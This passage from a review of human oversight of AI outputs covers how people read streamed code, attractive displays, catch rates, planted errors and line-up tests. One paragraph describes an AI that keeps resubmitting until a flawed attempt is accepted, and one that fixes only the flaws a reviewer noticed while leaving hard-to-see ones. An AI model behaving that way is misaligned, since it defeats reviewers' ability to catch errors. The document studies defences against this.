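In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) studied where people look when code appears on a screen as it does in AI tools. They showed three short Java programs to 53 people with at least basic Java experience. Each person saw one program appear all at once, another character by character, and the third in meaningful pieces, such as the outline of a loop followed by its details. The eye-tracking data were usable for 44 of them.

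People looked at more places, for less time each, when the whole program was visible than when the code appeared gradually. They also made longer jumps between places and went back more often. Code that appeared in pieces held their gaze longer than code that appeared one character at a time, but scores on a comprehension quiz were almost the same, at 5.00 and 4.93. Su and colleagues think the quizzes were too easy to reveal differences.

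They suggest that closer reading might help people notice defects, but they didn't test this. They also slowed the code to one token (a word or symbol) every 200 to 340 milliseconds. The GPT-5 models they cite produce about 99 tokens per second, which is 20 to 34 times as fast. About 60% of participants said that with real AI tools they wait until the code is complete before reading it. The gorilla experiment also showed that people can look straight at something without noticing it.

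### Attractive displays

An AI model can make a broken app look professional with little extra work, so it matters whether people trust an app just because it looks good. Older experiments had conflicting results. In 2000, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar had people use simulated cash machines and found that the more attractive ones seemed easier to use, whether or not they really were. In 2012, Tuch and colleagues had 80 people use different versions of an online shop and found that its looks didn't affect how easy it seemed to use, but that people found the shop more attractive if it had been easy to use.

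In 2014, Tal and Wansink reported that more people believed a drug worked when its description came with a chart that added no information. Dragicevic and Jansen tried to replicate this in four experiments, published in 2018, and found that the text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone.

None of these experiments measured whether people accept more faulty AI outputs when the display looks good. The nearest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants were more confident about wrong answers in an interface that put green ticks beside the requirements. But a tick does more than decorate the display, because it indicates that something is correct. Misleading signs that an output has been checked are probably a greater danger than attractive colours.

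### What gets through

The share of accepted outputs that are flawed depends on how often the AI makes mistakes as well as on the viewer. Let f be the share of all outputs that are flawed, c the catch rate and a the false alarm rate. The viewer accepts a share f(1 − c) that is flawed and a share (1 − f)(1 − a) that is sound, so

flawed share of accepted outputs = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

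The following values are illustrative, though the two catch rates come from the test of Cope-and-Drag's layouts:

| Flawed outputs (f) | Catch rate (c) | False alarm rate (a) | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 71% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 71% | 5% | 23% |

The better display cuts the share of accepted outputs that are flawed roughly in half. But if the AI gets half of its outputs wrong, almost a quarter of what the viewer accepts is still flawed.

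The table uses the same catch rate, 71%, whether flaws are common or rare, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that the rate will fall as the AI improves. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, a viewer checking 1,000 outputs would miss 7% of the flawed ones if 500 were flawed, or 35. If only ten were flawed, the viewer would miss 30%, or three. There would be 50 times fewer flawed outputs, but the viewer would miss only about 12 times fewer. These miss rates come from a different task, so the exact numbers won't carry over to apps.

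The formula also assumes that a rejection is final. Suppose an AI takes on 100 tasks, of which it does 90 correctly and cannot do the other ten. After each rejection it submits a new attempt. If the viewer catches 71% of flawed attempts, independently each time, the chance of accepting a flawed one within n attempts is 1 − 0.71ⁿ:

| Attempts at a task the AI can't do | Chance that the viewer accepts one |
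|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 97% |

With no limit on attempts, the viewer eventually accepts a flawed output for all ten tasks, so 10% of the accepted outputs are flawed, the same share as with no review. Raising the catch rate to 90% only delays this, since the viewer still has a 65% chance of accepting a flawed output within ten attempts.

Resubmission does much less damage if the AI can do every task and each new attempt has the same 10% chance of being flawed. The formula then still gives the share of accepted outputs that are flawed.

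Real attempts are not independent. A viewer who has spotted a flaw will look for it again, which helps if the AI repeats the mistake. But an AI that responds to feedback may correct only what the viewer noticed, leaving the flaws that are hardest to see. Training on human feedback can have a similar effect, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A sensible precaution is to show the viewer the number of earlier attempts and to send the task to an expert after two or three rejections.

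### Planted errors

Many countries require airports to test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. AI outputs could include planted errors in the same way.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding displays with known targets and feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant change in false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

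However, when people had to look for both T and O but only one appeared in the planted displays, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. Planting overlapping text in an app would therefore probably not help its owner notice a missing permission.

Other remedies have a mixed record:

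| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they answer | Did not remove the effect |
| Showing half of the items at a time | Did not reduce the effect |
| Showing people where they hadn't looked | Did not help |
| Adding a second searcher | Helped in some studies but not in others |
| Rewarding some targets more than others | Improved detection of rare targets |
| Letting people correct their previous answer | Cut misses of rare targets from 27% to 10% |

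Becker and colleagues review the first four, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* covers the third. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports the result on rewards, and also that rarity influenced people more than rewards did. Fleck and Mitroff tested corrections and concluded that people often recognize a target just after pressing the wrong key. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that corrections didn't solve the problem in a harder search of simulated baggage, though an undo button still takes little effort to add.

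Feedback needs some care. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "absent" in studies that gave feedback after every decision, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Congratulating reviewers on every correct approval could make them less likely to object.

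Planted errors can also measure a reviewer's catch rate. If someone catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70%. If the same person finds seven real flaws, there were probably about ten, so about three got through. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to see as the real ones. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The tool must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the output.

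### Comparisons and line-ups

A flaw can be easier to notice beside a version without it. Suppose the teacher runs two coin programs with the same presses, and one grid ends with all heads while the other has a tail in the centre. The difference is obvious even if the teacher doesn't know which program is wrong. BigCodeArena and APEL both let people compare results, but neither tested whether people catch more flaws this way than when they see one result at a time.

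Changing the question may help too. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of answering "present" or "absent". The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but with this method people pick something even when a display has no target. When other researchers added a yes-or-no question about the chosen item, the effect came back.

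Statisticians can avoid this problem with the *line-up test*, which Buja and colleagues proposed in 2009. A computer hides the plot of the real data among plots of random data, usually 19 of them, and somebody who hasn't seen the real plot picks the one that stands out. If the real data have no unusual pattern, the viewer will pick the real plot one time in 20, so the false alarm rate is 5%. Two viewers working independently would both pick it one time in 400.

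A marketing manager who knows no statistics may be able to discover that an AI model for predicting weekly sales ignores holidays. The computer plots the model's errors in week order, then makes 19 more plots with the same errors shuffled. If the manager can pick out the real plot, the model has probably missed something that depends on time. The manager can then check which weeks had the large errors and may recognize them as holidays.

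Majumder, Hofmann and Cook compared line-ups with conventional statistical tests on simulated data and found that people did about as well as the tests. If a viewer picks the wrong plot, the model may still be flawed, because the pattern may be too faint to see. Line-ups also require a way to generate convincing plots without the flaw. Shuffling works for a list of errors, but there is no comparable way to make 19 sound versions of a school-trip app.
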